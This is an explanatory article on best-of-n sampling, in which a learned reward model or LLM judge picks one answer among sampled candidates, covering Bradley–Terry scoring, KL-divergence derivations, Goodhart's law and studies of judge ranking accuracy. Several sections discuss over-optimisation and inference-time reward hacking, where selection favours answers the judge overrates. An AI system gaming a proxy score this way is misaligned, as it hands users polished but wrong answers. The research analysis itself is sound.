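# Who selects AI output when a learned judge chooses among sampled candidates

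## How sampling and selection produce one answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Two runs on the same question therefore tend to give different answers. Many AI systems run the model several times, have a second learned model score or compare the answers, and return only the top-ranked one. The simplest version is best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of answers drawn. Researchers also call it rejection sampling or reranking.

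The generator, the model that writes, produces n candidates for a single prompt. The judge, also a learned model, scores each candidate or compares candidates with one another. A selection rule then uses the judge's output to choose one candidate, usually the one with the top score, and the system returns it word for word. The user ordinarily never sees the others, so the judge determines which text the user reads without writing any of it.

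In this invented example, someone asks why the Moon looks bigger near the horizon. The enlargement arises in human perception, since a camera records a disc of almost the same width whether the Moon is low or high. The generator samples four candidate answers. The proxy score in the table is the judge's number, which stands in for quality. The true quality is the mark out of 10 that an astronomer with time to check would give.

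| Candidate | Content | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three curt sentences: it is an illusion, photographs show the same size, the cause is still in dispute | 0.4 | 9 |
| B | Four polished paragraphs on how thick air near the horizon acts as a lens and magnifies the disc | 1.9 | 2 |
| C | An illusion, correctly, with the false addition that the Moon is also nearer at moonrise | 1.1 | 6 |
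| D | A clear account of the phases of the Moon, which nobody asked about | −0.8 | 1 |

The rule takes the highest proxy score, so the system returns B, a well-written wrong answer, although the generator also wrote A. Choosing one of the four at random would have given an average quality of 4.5, while B's quality is 2. Judges do better than this on average, which is why people use them.

### Why the candidates differ

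The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). An early draw therefore affects every later one. If an answer happens to begin with "The atmosphere", an explanation about air, such as candidate B, becomes likely.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so all n candidates come out essentially the same and the judge has nothing to choose between. Higher temperatures make the candidates more varied but the typical one somewhat worse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study of models that summarise Reddit posts, found that temperature zero gave better single summaries than higher settings did.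 Selection at a higher temperature must therefore make up for that loss in quality before it improves the final answer. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), another OpenAI study, in which a model browsed the web before it answered, used human evaluations to tune the temperature and arrived at 0.8. Its candidates also differed because each run issued its own searches and opened its own pages, so the answers were based on different sources.

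The pool also sets a limit. Had all four candidates blamed the air, no judge could have returned the right explanation.

### How a reward model learns to score

The judge in the example is a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. It is usually trained on human comparisons, in which a labeller sees one prompt with two answers and marks the better one. This is much easier than writing an ideal answer or giving an absolute score. Liu and colleagues cite a case from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a current source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records that preference but not the reason for it, which could be the right name, the fuller sentence or the polite caution.

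To turn such labels into scores, researchers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(B beats A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For the Moon answers the difference is 1.9 − 0.4 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that labellers would choose the wrong answer over the right one 82% of the time. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make labellers' real choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. Here the penalty is about 0.2 if the labeller picked B and 1.7 if the labeller picked A. In the second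 case, the adjustment pushes A's score up and B's down.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to all four scores would not change any prediction or the winner. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A high score therefore does not guarantee a good answer, and one candidate ranks first even when every candidate in the pool is wrong.

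Engineers usually build the judge from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Both OpenAI teams started with a model they had already trained to do the task, so the judge and the generator derived from a common model. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Nakano and colleagues trained their judge on about 16,000 comparisons, kept another 5,500 for evaluation, and counted a tie as half a win for each side.

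The labels are noisy, and they reflect the labellers' instructions as well as their taste. In the summarisation study, the researchers wanted summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgement, and hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. Researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so even a perfect copy of one researcher would have disagreed with a colleague about one time in four.

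### How an LLM judge works instead

The other common judge, an LLM judge, is a general-purpose language model that needs no comparison data of its own. It receives the candidates together with written instructions for judging them. *Back to Basics* (2024) includes the full wording of two such prompts for GPT-4, which were used to evaluate trained models rather than to pick answers for users. The summarisation prompt asks which of two summaries better covers the most important points of a forum post without irrelevant detail, and adds that a good summary is precise and concise. GPT-4 must write one sentence comparing the two, then, on a new line, name the summary it prefers. The prompt for chatbot replies asks only which response is "more helpful" and allows the verdict "Neither".

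A judge that compares two answers at a time needs a scheme for larger pools. Comparing every pair among four candidates takes six comparisons. A knock-out takes only three, but its result can depend on the draw if the verdicts are inconsistent. Alternatively, the judge can check each candidate separately. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had a single model write many responses and then verify them for correctness. Scaling up this simple procedure raised the performance of Google's Gemini v1.5 Pro above that of OpenAI's o1-Preview on several popular reasoning benchmarks of the time.

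An LLM judge's standard of quality comes partly from its rubric, which anyone can read and edit. The rest comes from the meaning words like "helpful" acquired during the model's training.

### Proxy score, true quality and Goodhart's law

Developers use a reward model's predictions as a proxy for goals that people can check only slowly and carefully. OpenAI gives helpfulness and factual accuracy as examples in a post on the mathematics of this problem. The proxy may be wrong because the reward model predicts the labellers' choices badly, or because the labellers themselves choose badly. Someone who has never looked into the Moon illusion could well mark B above A in good faith, and a reward model that learned from such labels would be reproducing its training data faithfully when it gave B the top score. OpenAI acknowledges that labellers may choose badly but leaves this out of its analysis.

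Selection puts pressure on both gaps, an effect usually described by Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on learning from human feedback, traces both wordings. For a judge, the regularity is that answers with higher proxy scores are usually better. Picking the highest of many scores favours answers the judge overrates as well as good ones, since an error in an answer's favour raises its score just as quality does. Over-optimisation is the range in which more selection raises the proxy score but lowers true quality.

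### Measuring how far selection moves the output

Researchers generally measure the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers that the whole system returns and the answers that the generator alone would give. For each answer, they divide the probability that the system returns it by the probability that the generator writes it in a single draw, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over everything the system returns. It is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One bit corresponds to a doubling of probability and one nat to a factor of about 2.72, so a nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if n is 1 or if the judge picks at random.

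OpenAI's post describes a system that keeps sampling until an answer falls into a chosen set. The divergence is then the negative logarithm of the chance that a single sample falls into that set. If the set is the quarter of answers that the judge scores highest, every answer in it becomes four times as probable, and the divergence is 2 bits, or about 1.39 nats. Best-of-4 moves the distribution less, because all four candidates can miss the top quarter.

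OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning in settings such as summarisation moved the output around 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to move it as far. This measure doesn't show whether the output improved, because a judge that ranked answers by their number of commas could move it as far as an excellent judge could.

### From summaries to web answers

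Scoring by learned comparison is older than chatbots. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to work on ranking search results, which often used records of the links people clicked as feedback. Their main method was reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's parameters so that it writes higher-scoring text. In a side experiment with best-of-n, they used different measures to choose among growing numbers of sampled summaries and had people rate the winners. Selection by ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, stopped helping sooner and at a lower level of human preference than selection by the reward models.

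Best-of-n became the main method in WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 to search the web through text commands and write referenced answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The baseline model imitated human demonstrations. They sampled 64 answers to each question from the largest baseline model and returned the one that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred these answers to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a version trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

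The team offers several possible explanations without testing them separately. Sixty-four attempts use more computation than one. They also let the system visit many more sites on an unpredictable web and judge with hindsight what it found. Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning needs careful tuning. Finally, the reward model had trained mostly on answers from the baseline and from best-of-n, so it may have been more reliable on that kind of text, which limits what the comparison proves. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-n alone.

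One of the failures the team picked out resembles the Moon example. The best-of-64 system was asked a trick question about whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, and it replied that thought can make wishes come true. The published example gives only the winning answer, so it doesn't show whether the fault lay with the generator, which may have written nothing better in 64 attempts, or with the judge, which may have scored a true answer lower.

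### Uses that the laboratories document

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers sampled many independent lines of reasoning and chose among them by majority vote, by a second copy of Claude, or by a learned scoring function. With a scoring model and the compute of 256 samples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and kept improving past the point where majority voting levelled off. Anthropic said the model it had just deployed did not have this feature.

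Anthropic applied the idea to code in results it published with the announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. For the "high compute" result, it sampled several attempts at each programming task, discarded those that broke the visible tests in the repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with an average of 77.2% without the extra computation. It is unclear how much of the 4.8-point gain came from the scoring model, because the tests had already removed some bad attempts.

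OpenAI sells models that use parallel test-time compute, which means running extra computation side by side while the model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking in this setting. OpenAI (2026) likewise describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with parallel test-time compute, and evaluates it separately in certain cases because the setting could materially change the risks. Parallel computation can also end in a vote or a merged answer, so these descriptions alone do not show that a learned judge picks the output.

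### The question of authorship

Answer B was the result of the generator, the judge and decisions made by several people. The generator wrote every word of B, and the system could return only an answer that the generator had sampled. But the generator also wrote A, which lost only because of the judge's scores. Those scores came from people who had marked one answer above another, under instructions that other people had written. The labellers did not all hold the same view. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model treats all annotators as sharing one scale of preference, and they ask whether the right target is an average, a subgroup's view, a personal one or some robust aggregate. Somebody also set n to 4, and with n at 1 the judge's scores would not have affected the result. If the judge had been a prompted language model, somebody would have written its rubric too, and a line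 asking for a check against photographs might have been enough to return A.

The effective author here is the person or component whose preferences best explain why the system produced this output rather than another. It could be the generator, the judge, the people whose comparisons trained the judge, or whoever chose the rubric and the number of candidates, n.

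## How choosing the best of n changes the distribution of answers

Best-of-n sampling is equivalent to drawing one answer from a new distribution. A short formula relates that distribution to the generator's own.

Let y be one possible answer, and let F be the share of the generator's answers that the judge scores below it. Assume for the moment that no two answers tie, and that the generator has so many possible answers that it almost never writes the same one twice. The system returns y when one of the n candidates is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. The answer y can turn up in any of n places, and the others all score lower with probability F^(n−1), because the draws are independent. So:

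probability that the system returns y = n · F^(n−1) × probability that the generator writes y in one draw

Suppose B, the polished wrong answer about the Moon, outscores 90% of the generator's answers to that question, and A, the curt right one, outscores 40%. With n at 4, selection multiplies the probability of B by 4 × 0.9³, or about 2.9, and the probability of A by 4 × 0.4³, or about 0.26. The multiplier equals 1 at about the 63rd percentile, so the top 37% of answers become more likely and the rest less likely. Selection halves the probability of an answer with the median score when n is 4, and reduces it to 1/2,048 of its original value when n is 16.

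### The factor-n limit

F cannot exceed 1, so the multiplier cannot exceed n. This limit holds even without the assumptions about ties and repeats, because the chance that y appears among n draws is at most n times its chance in one draw, and the system can return only an answer that was drawn. The limit applies to every judge, including an LLM judge with inconsistent verdicts, and to kinds of answer as well as single texts. If the generator gives some kind of answer once in a million draws, best-of-64 returns it at most about once in 15,600 times. If the generator never gives that kind of answer, best-of-64 never returns it, however highly the judge would have scored it.

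A judge that scores a rare kind of answer high can make it at most n times as common, but there is no such limit on how much rarer a low score can make an answer. Suppose the generator writes its lowest-scoring answer 10% of the time. Best-of-4 returns that answer only when all four candidates are copies of it, which happens once in 10,000 times, a thousand times less often than the generator writes it. A judge can therefore almost eliminate a common kind of answer by scoring it low.

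### Deriving the KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplier over the answers that the system returns:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln F for the returned answer)

F is a percentile, so in a single draw it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It follows that −ln F has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the distribution that describes waiting times for a random event. The returned answer has the highest F of the n candidates and hence the smallest −ln F. The shortest of n such waits averages 1/n, so the average of ln F is −1/n, and:

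KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL in nats | KL in bits | Share of answers that become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 17% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 0.7% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.02% |

For large n, each doubling of the number of candidates adds about 0.69 nats of divergence. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion candidates, although divergence can accumulate across choices when a system selects repeatedly within one answer.

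When n is large, the divergence of best-of-n from the generator's distribution is almost one nat below ln n, which OpenAI describes as a natural first guess because best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares best-of-n with the generator by win rate, the chance that the judge scores the returned answer above a fresh draw from the generator, with a tie counting as half a win. The win rate for best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1), because the best of n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be any of them, and n of them belong to the selecting system.

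Best-of-4 can therefore win 80% of the time with a divergence of 0.64 nats. A system that keeps sampling until an answer reaches the top quarter also needs four draws on average. It wins more often, 87.5% of the time, but its divergence is 1.39 nats. To reduce that to 0.64 nats, it would have to accept the top 53% of answers, and its win rate would drop to 74%, below best-of-4's.

The win rate measures success by the judge's own scores. For n = 64 it is 98.5%, but the people in the WebGPT study preferred the best-of-64 answer to the baseline's only 68% of the time. Errors by the judge and disagreement among the people comparing the answers could each explain part of that difference.

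### When the formula is only an upper bound

The KL formula is exact if no single answer has a noticeable share of the generator's probability and the judge never gives two answers the same score. Researchers often quoted it as exact without stating these conditions. Beirami and colleagues proved that for a finite set of possible answers it is an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be far smaller than the formula gives.

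A simple example is a generator with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^n. The better answer's probability can at most double, from 1/2 to 1, so the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the generator's never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n is. At n = 64, the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n gives 3.17 nats, well above that limit.

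Ties have the same effect. Suppose an LLM judge can only pass or fail an answer, and it passes half of what the generator writes. If the system chooses at random among the candidates that pass, selection cannot shift the output distribution by more than one bit, even when every candidate is a different text. A judge that gives marks from 1 to 5 can make finer distinctions, but the shift still has a limit, which depends on how often the generator's answers earn the top mark.

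For a finite list of answers without ties, Beirami and colleagues replace the density formula with a difference:

probability that the system returns y = (share scoring at or below y)^n − (share scoring below y)^n

The probability that best-of-n returns an answer y is the chance that no candidate beats y minus the chance that every candidate is worse than y. For example, a generator might have three possible answers, which it writes 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, in order from worst to best. Best-of-4 returns the worst with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, the middle one with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴, or 64.8%, and the best with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. The KL divergence from the generator's original distribution is 0.45 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

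The size of the error depends on δ, the probability of the most likely answer. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is below 0.01 nats. Long answers usually meet that condition because the generator can word them in so many ways, but short factual answers do not. With Google's Gemma 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at around 20 candidates. If a generator answers "Paris" 90% of the time, selection can multiply that probability by at most 1.11.

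Because the formula overstates the divergence, published graphs that rely on it make best-of-n look less efficient than it is. The proof also applies to the wording and the content separately. Sixty-four differently worded paragraphs may contain only two distinct explanations of the Moon illusion, and selection changes the distribution of explanations less than it changes the distribution of texts.

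### Diminishing returns in the proxy score

If the judge's scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution and are measured in standard deviations from the generator's average, the expected score of the returned answer is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for it. For the maximum, the integral averages the score x with weight n · Φ(x)^(n−1) times the normal density, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This weight is the best-of-n density with Φ in place of F.

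| n | Expected top score | Most that any method could gain at the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

The values for 4 and 16 come from a University of Washington table. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways of computing the expected maximum, and its fitted polynomial gives 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 candidates, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give the approximation (0.2069 · ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. They report that it is accurate up to n = 100 million, where the expected top score is still only about 5.7.

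Going from one candidate to four raises the expected score by 1.03 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.73. The gain in the judge's own units is the tabulated figure times the standard deviation of its scores on that prompt, so it is smaller when the candidates are similar, for instance at a low temperature.

The last column follows from a result by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model rewards as normally distributed with standard deviation σ and prove that a system whose output diverges from the generator's by K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). Their proof bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, then picks the t that minimizes the bound. The same argument applies to a judge's scores if those are normal. The divergence of best-of-n grows roughly as ln n, so its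 maximum gain grows roughly as the square root of ln n. In the table, best-of-n achieves between 91% and 94% of the maximum gain for its divergence.

Real scores may not be normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that a straight line in √KL looked similar to the proxy scores from their best-of-n experiments but did not fit them well. The expected maximum also describes only the proxy score, not true quality.

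### Estimating every smaller n from one sample

In an appendix to the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues describe an efficient way to estimate how true quality changes with n. They draw one pool of N answers to a question and calculate what would happen if best-of-n were applied to every possible subset of n answers from the pool. Running best-of-n many times for each n and averaging the quality of the winners would waste many samples, because each run uses n candidates to produce one measurement and the runs for n = 16 contribute nothing to the estimate for n = 8.

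The estimate can be computed without listing the subsets. If the pool is sorted by proxy score from rank 1 (lowest) to rank N (highest), the answer at rank i has the highest score in a subset when the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) such subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Dividing by C(N, n), the total number of subsets, gives the answer's weight. The estimate is the weighted average of true quality.

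The four Moon answers make a pool with N = 4. From lowest to highest proxy score they are D, A, C and B, with true qualities 1, 9, 6 and 2. For n = 2 there are six pairs. A has the higher proxy score in one pair, C in two and B in three, so the estimated quality is (9 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 2 × 3)/6, or 4.5. For n = 3 there are four subsets. C has the highest proxy score in one and B in three, so the estimate is (6 × 1 + 2 × 3)/4, or 3. Applying the same weights to the proxy scores completes the table.

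| n | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 2.0 |

A single pool is enough to estimate the whole curve. In this invented example, the proxy score rises at every step while true quality stays flat and then falls. The estimator is unbiased even though the subsets overlap, because the winner of each subset is a fair sample of best-of-n. It is least reliable when n is close to N, because there are few subsets and one misjudged answer can largely determine the result, as B does here. Researchers therefore average over many questions.

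The method still needs a measure of true quality for every answer in the pool. Nakano and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the comparison data. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected it to become too optimistic for much larger n, since strong enough selection would eventually favor answers that both reward models overrate. Gao and colleagues used the same estimator to measure how a larger "gold" reward model scored the winners at every n up to the size of their pool.

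### Comparison with KL-penalised reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning against a reward model usually carries a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The training maximises the average score minus KL/β, where a larger β means a weaker penalty. One distribution achieves the maximum:

new probability of y ∝ generator's probability of y × e^(β × score of y)

Researchers call this an exponential tilt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that the tilt uniquely maximises the penalised objective. For any distribution q, the objective equals a constant minus 1/β times the KL divergence from q to the tilt. This divergence is zero when q equals the tilt and positive otherwise.

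*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can sample from the tilt directly, because choosing even one token correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text. Reinforcement learning trains a model to approximate the tilt, while best-of-n produces a different but closely related distribution.

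The best-of-n multiplier can be written as n · e^((n−1) × ln F), which is an exponential tilt with score ln F and β = n − 1. Best-of-n therefore produces exactly the target distribution of KL-penalised reinforcement learning in which an answer's score is the logarithm of its percentile. On that scale, moving from the 1st percentile to the 50th adds 3.9 units and moving from the 50th to the very top adds only 0.7, which is why best-of-n suppresses low-scoring answers so strongly. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for single-step output, best-of-n and KL-penalised reinforcement learning on the judge's scores give the same distribution only when those scores have a fixed maximum and thin out exponentially below it. Normally distributed scores don't meet this condition.

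The tilt also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while best-of-n uses only their order. In the Moon example, with β at 1, the gap of 0.8 between B and C means the tilt multiplies the odds of B against C by 2.2. Doubling every score and leaving β unchanged would raise that factor to 5, but best-of-n would return the same winners.

Beirami and colleagues' three-answer generator shows how much the distributions can differ. In the last column, each answer's score is its win rate against a random draw, and β is chosen so that the divergence equals that of best-of-4, 0.45 nats.

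| Answer | Generator | Best-of-4 | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 30% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Middle | 60% | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Best | 10% | 34.4% | 40.8% |

The tilt returns the worst answer five times as often as best-of-4 does. It also makes the best answer slightly more than four times as likely as it was originally, an increase best-of-4 cannot produce. Yet their win rates are close, at 72.4% for the tilt and 71.7% for best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole range of divergences for this generator.

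*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) showed that the divergence per token between the best-of-n and tilted distributions shrinks towards zero as the output lengthens, provided n grows exponentially with length. That proof treated tokens as independent of one another. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend it to sequences in which each token depends on the preceding context, with a score that adds up over the sequence. But the required n is far too large to be practical. With a limit of 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer would need about 485 million candidates, so these theorems are little help in understanding best-of-16. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), best-of-n at a fixed n is not guaranteed to come close to a given tilt. A softened version picks among the candidates at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the score, and its divergence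 from the tilt falls in proportion to 1/n.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

These comparisons concern the ideal target of reinforcement learning, but an actual training run can also increase divergence through changes that don't raise the score. Suppose a generator opens one answer in twenty with "Sure!" and training makes it do so every time but changes nothing else. This moves the output distribution by ln 20, or 3.0 nats, almost as far as best-of-64 does, without improving the answers. A tiny divergence can also matter a great deal. If one answer in a thousand contains dangerous advice, removing all such answers moves the distribution by only 0.001 nats.

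Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n did, both to raise true quality and to reach the point where true quality began to fall. They attribute this to how each method searches. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its divergence grows with ln n. In reinforcement learning, each training step starts from the model the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. OpenAI writes that "not all nats are equal": best-of-n makes better use of a small divergence, but reinforcement learning needs less computation to reach a large one. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. When they plotted true quality against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

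## How well judges rank answers to the same prompt

The formulas for best-of-n take the judge's ranking as given. Whether the top-ranked answer is good depends on how accurately the judge ranks, which varies with the kind of judge and how the system presents the candidates to it.

### Kinds of judge and their cost in calls

A reward model scores one answer per call, so n candidates take n calls. Each call takes little compute because the model processes the text once and generates none.

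A learned verifier works the same way but learns from different labels. Developers train an outcome verifier on solutions marked right or wrong, mostly in mathematics and programming, and it estimates the chance that a solution is correct. A step-level verifier, or process reward model, scores every step of a solution. To rank whole solutions, the system has to combine these scores into one number, for example by taking the lowest, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. A single pass over a finished solution can produce all its step scores, so ranking n solutions still takes about n calls.

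An LLM judge can also score one answer at a time, which researchers call pointwise judging, and it may be given a rubric written for the particular question. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and the software adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets and divides by the total of the positive weights. Judging four answers on ten criteria takes 40 calls if each criterion gets its own call. Putting all the criteria into one call per answer reduces that to four, but on medical and scientific questions it made the verdicts less accurate in seven of eight settings.

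Pairwise judging puts two answers into one call. Comparing every pair of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, and a knock-out takes n − 1. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knock-out in which m verifiers vote on each match, which multiplies the number of calls by m. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. They arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours, once in the first position and once in the second, so that any preference the judge has for a position cancels on average. They then take the k candidates that do best as pivots and compare every other candidate with each pivot.

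In listwise judging, the judge sees several or all of the candidates in one call. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, shuffle the candidates, split them into small groups and have the judge score the candidates in each group together. They repeat this with new groups and average the scores.

| Method | Calls for n candidates | n = 4 | n = 64 |
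|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | n | 4 | 64 |
| One answer and one of ten criteria per call | 10n | 40 | 640 |
| Knock-out | n − 1 | 3 | 63 |
| Ring and four pivots | n + 4(n − 4) + 6 | – | 310 |
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 2,016 |
| Random groups of four, one round | n/4 | 1 | 16 |
| Whole list at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A call costs more when it contains more text, so these counts understate the price of judging answers together.

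### Why only the order within a prompt matters

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) points out that a system that only selects among answers uses an LLM judge's criticism, however long, only to rank the candidates it already has. Changing the judge's scores doesn't change the output if the candidates for each prompt stay in the same order.

Common tests of judges pool answers to many prompts and compute the correlation between the judge's scores and a reference measure of quality. Part of that correlation comes from differences between prompts, so these tests don't isolate how well a judge ranks answers to the same prompt. For example, if most answers to an easy question are good and most answers to a hard one are bad, a judge can agree well with the reference by scoring the easy question's answers high and the hard one's low. That agreement doesn't help it choose among four answers to the hard question.

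In the preprint *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) splits each judge score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average, and splits reference quality the same way. The correlation between the two sets of deviations is the within-prompt correlation. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in reference quality. A judge that gave every answer its prompt's average quality would therefore reach an overall correlation of 0.9, the square root of 0.81, but all candidates for a prompt would tie and selection among them would be random.

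Landesberg measures the result of selection by recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best candidates − quality of random picks)

Each term is an average over prompts. Recovery is 100% for perfect selection, 0% for a judge that does as well as chance, and negative for one that does worse. In the Moon example, the judge's pick has quality 2, a random pick averages 4.5 and the best candidate has 9, so recovery is −56%.

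Landesberg gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection returns the 0.90 answer. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and gets about 0.74 on average, so recovery is zero.

Counting correctly ordered pairs is not enough to predict recovery. In the same example, a judge that put the 0.90 answer first and the other three in reverse order would get three of the six pairs right and have a recovery of 100%. A judge that put the 0.90 answer last but ordered the other three correctly would also get three pairs right, but it would return the 0.70 answer, for a recovery of −27%.

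### Overall agreement and weak selection

Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, a third from that model with different instructions, and the fourth from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

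GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all the answers and at 0.27 within prompts. Recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%), and GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Only 26% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 19% of the variance in the labels lay within prompts. Agreement within prompts therefore contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation (0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19)), and the rest came from agreement about which prompts had better answers.

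Landesberg also ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge did worse within prompts than overall. All five judges predate today's leading models, so the table is a better guide to how the measures relate than to the best recovery now possible. Landesberg recalibrated the scores with a function that preserved their order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery practically unchanged, as expected from the argument about order.

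The choice of candidates greatly affects these figures. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four apart. A test with many obviously bad answers therefore overstates how useful a judge is for choosing among similar ones.

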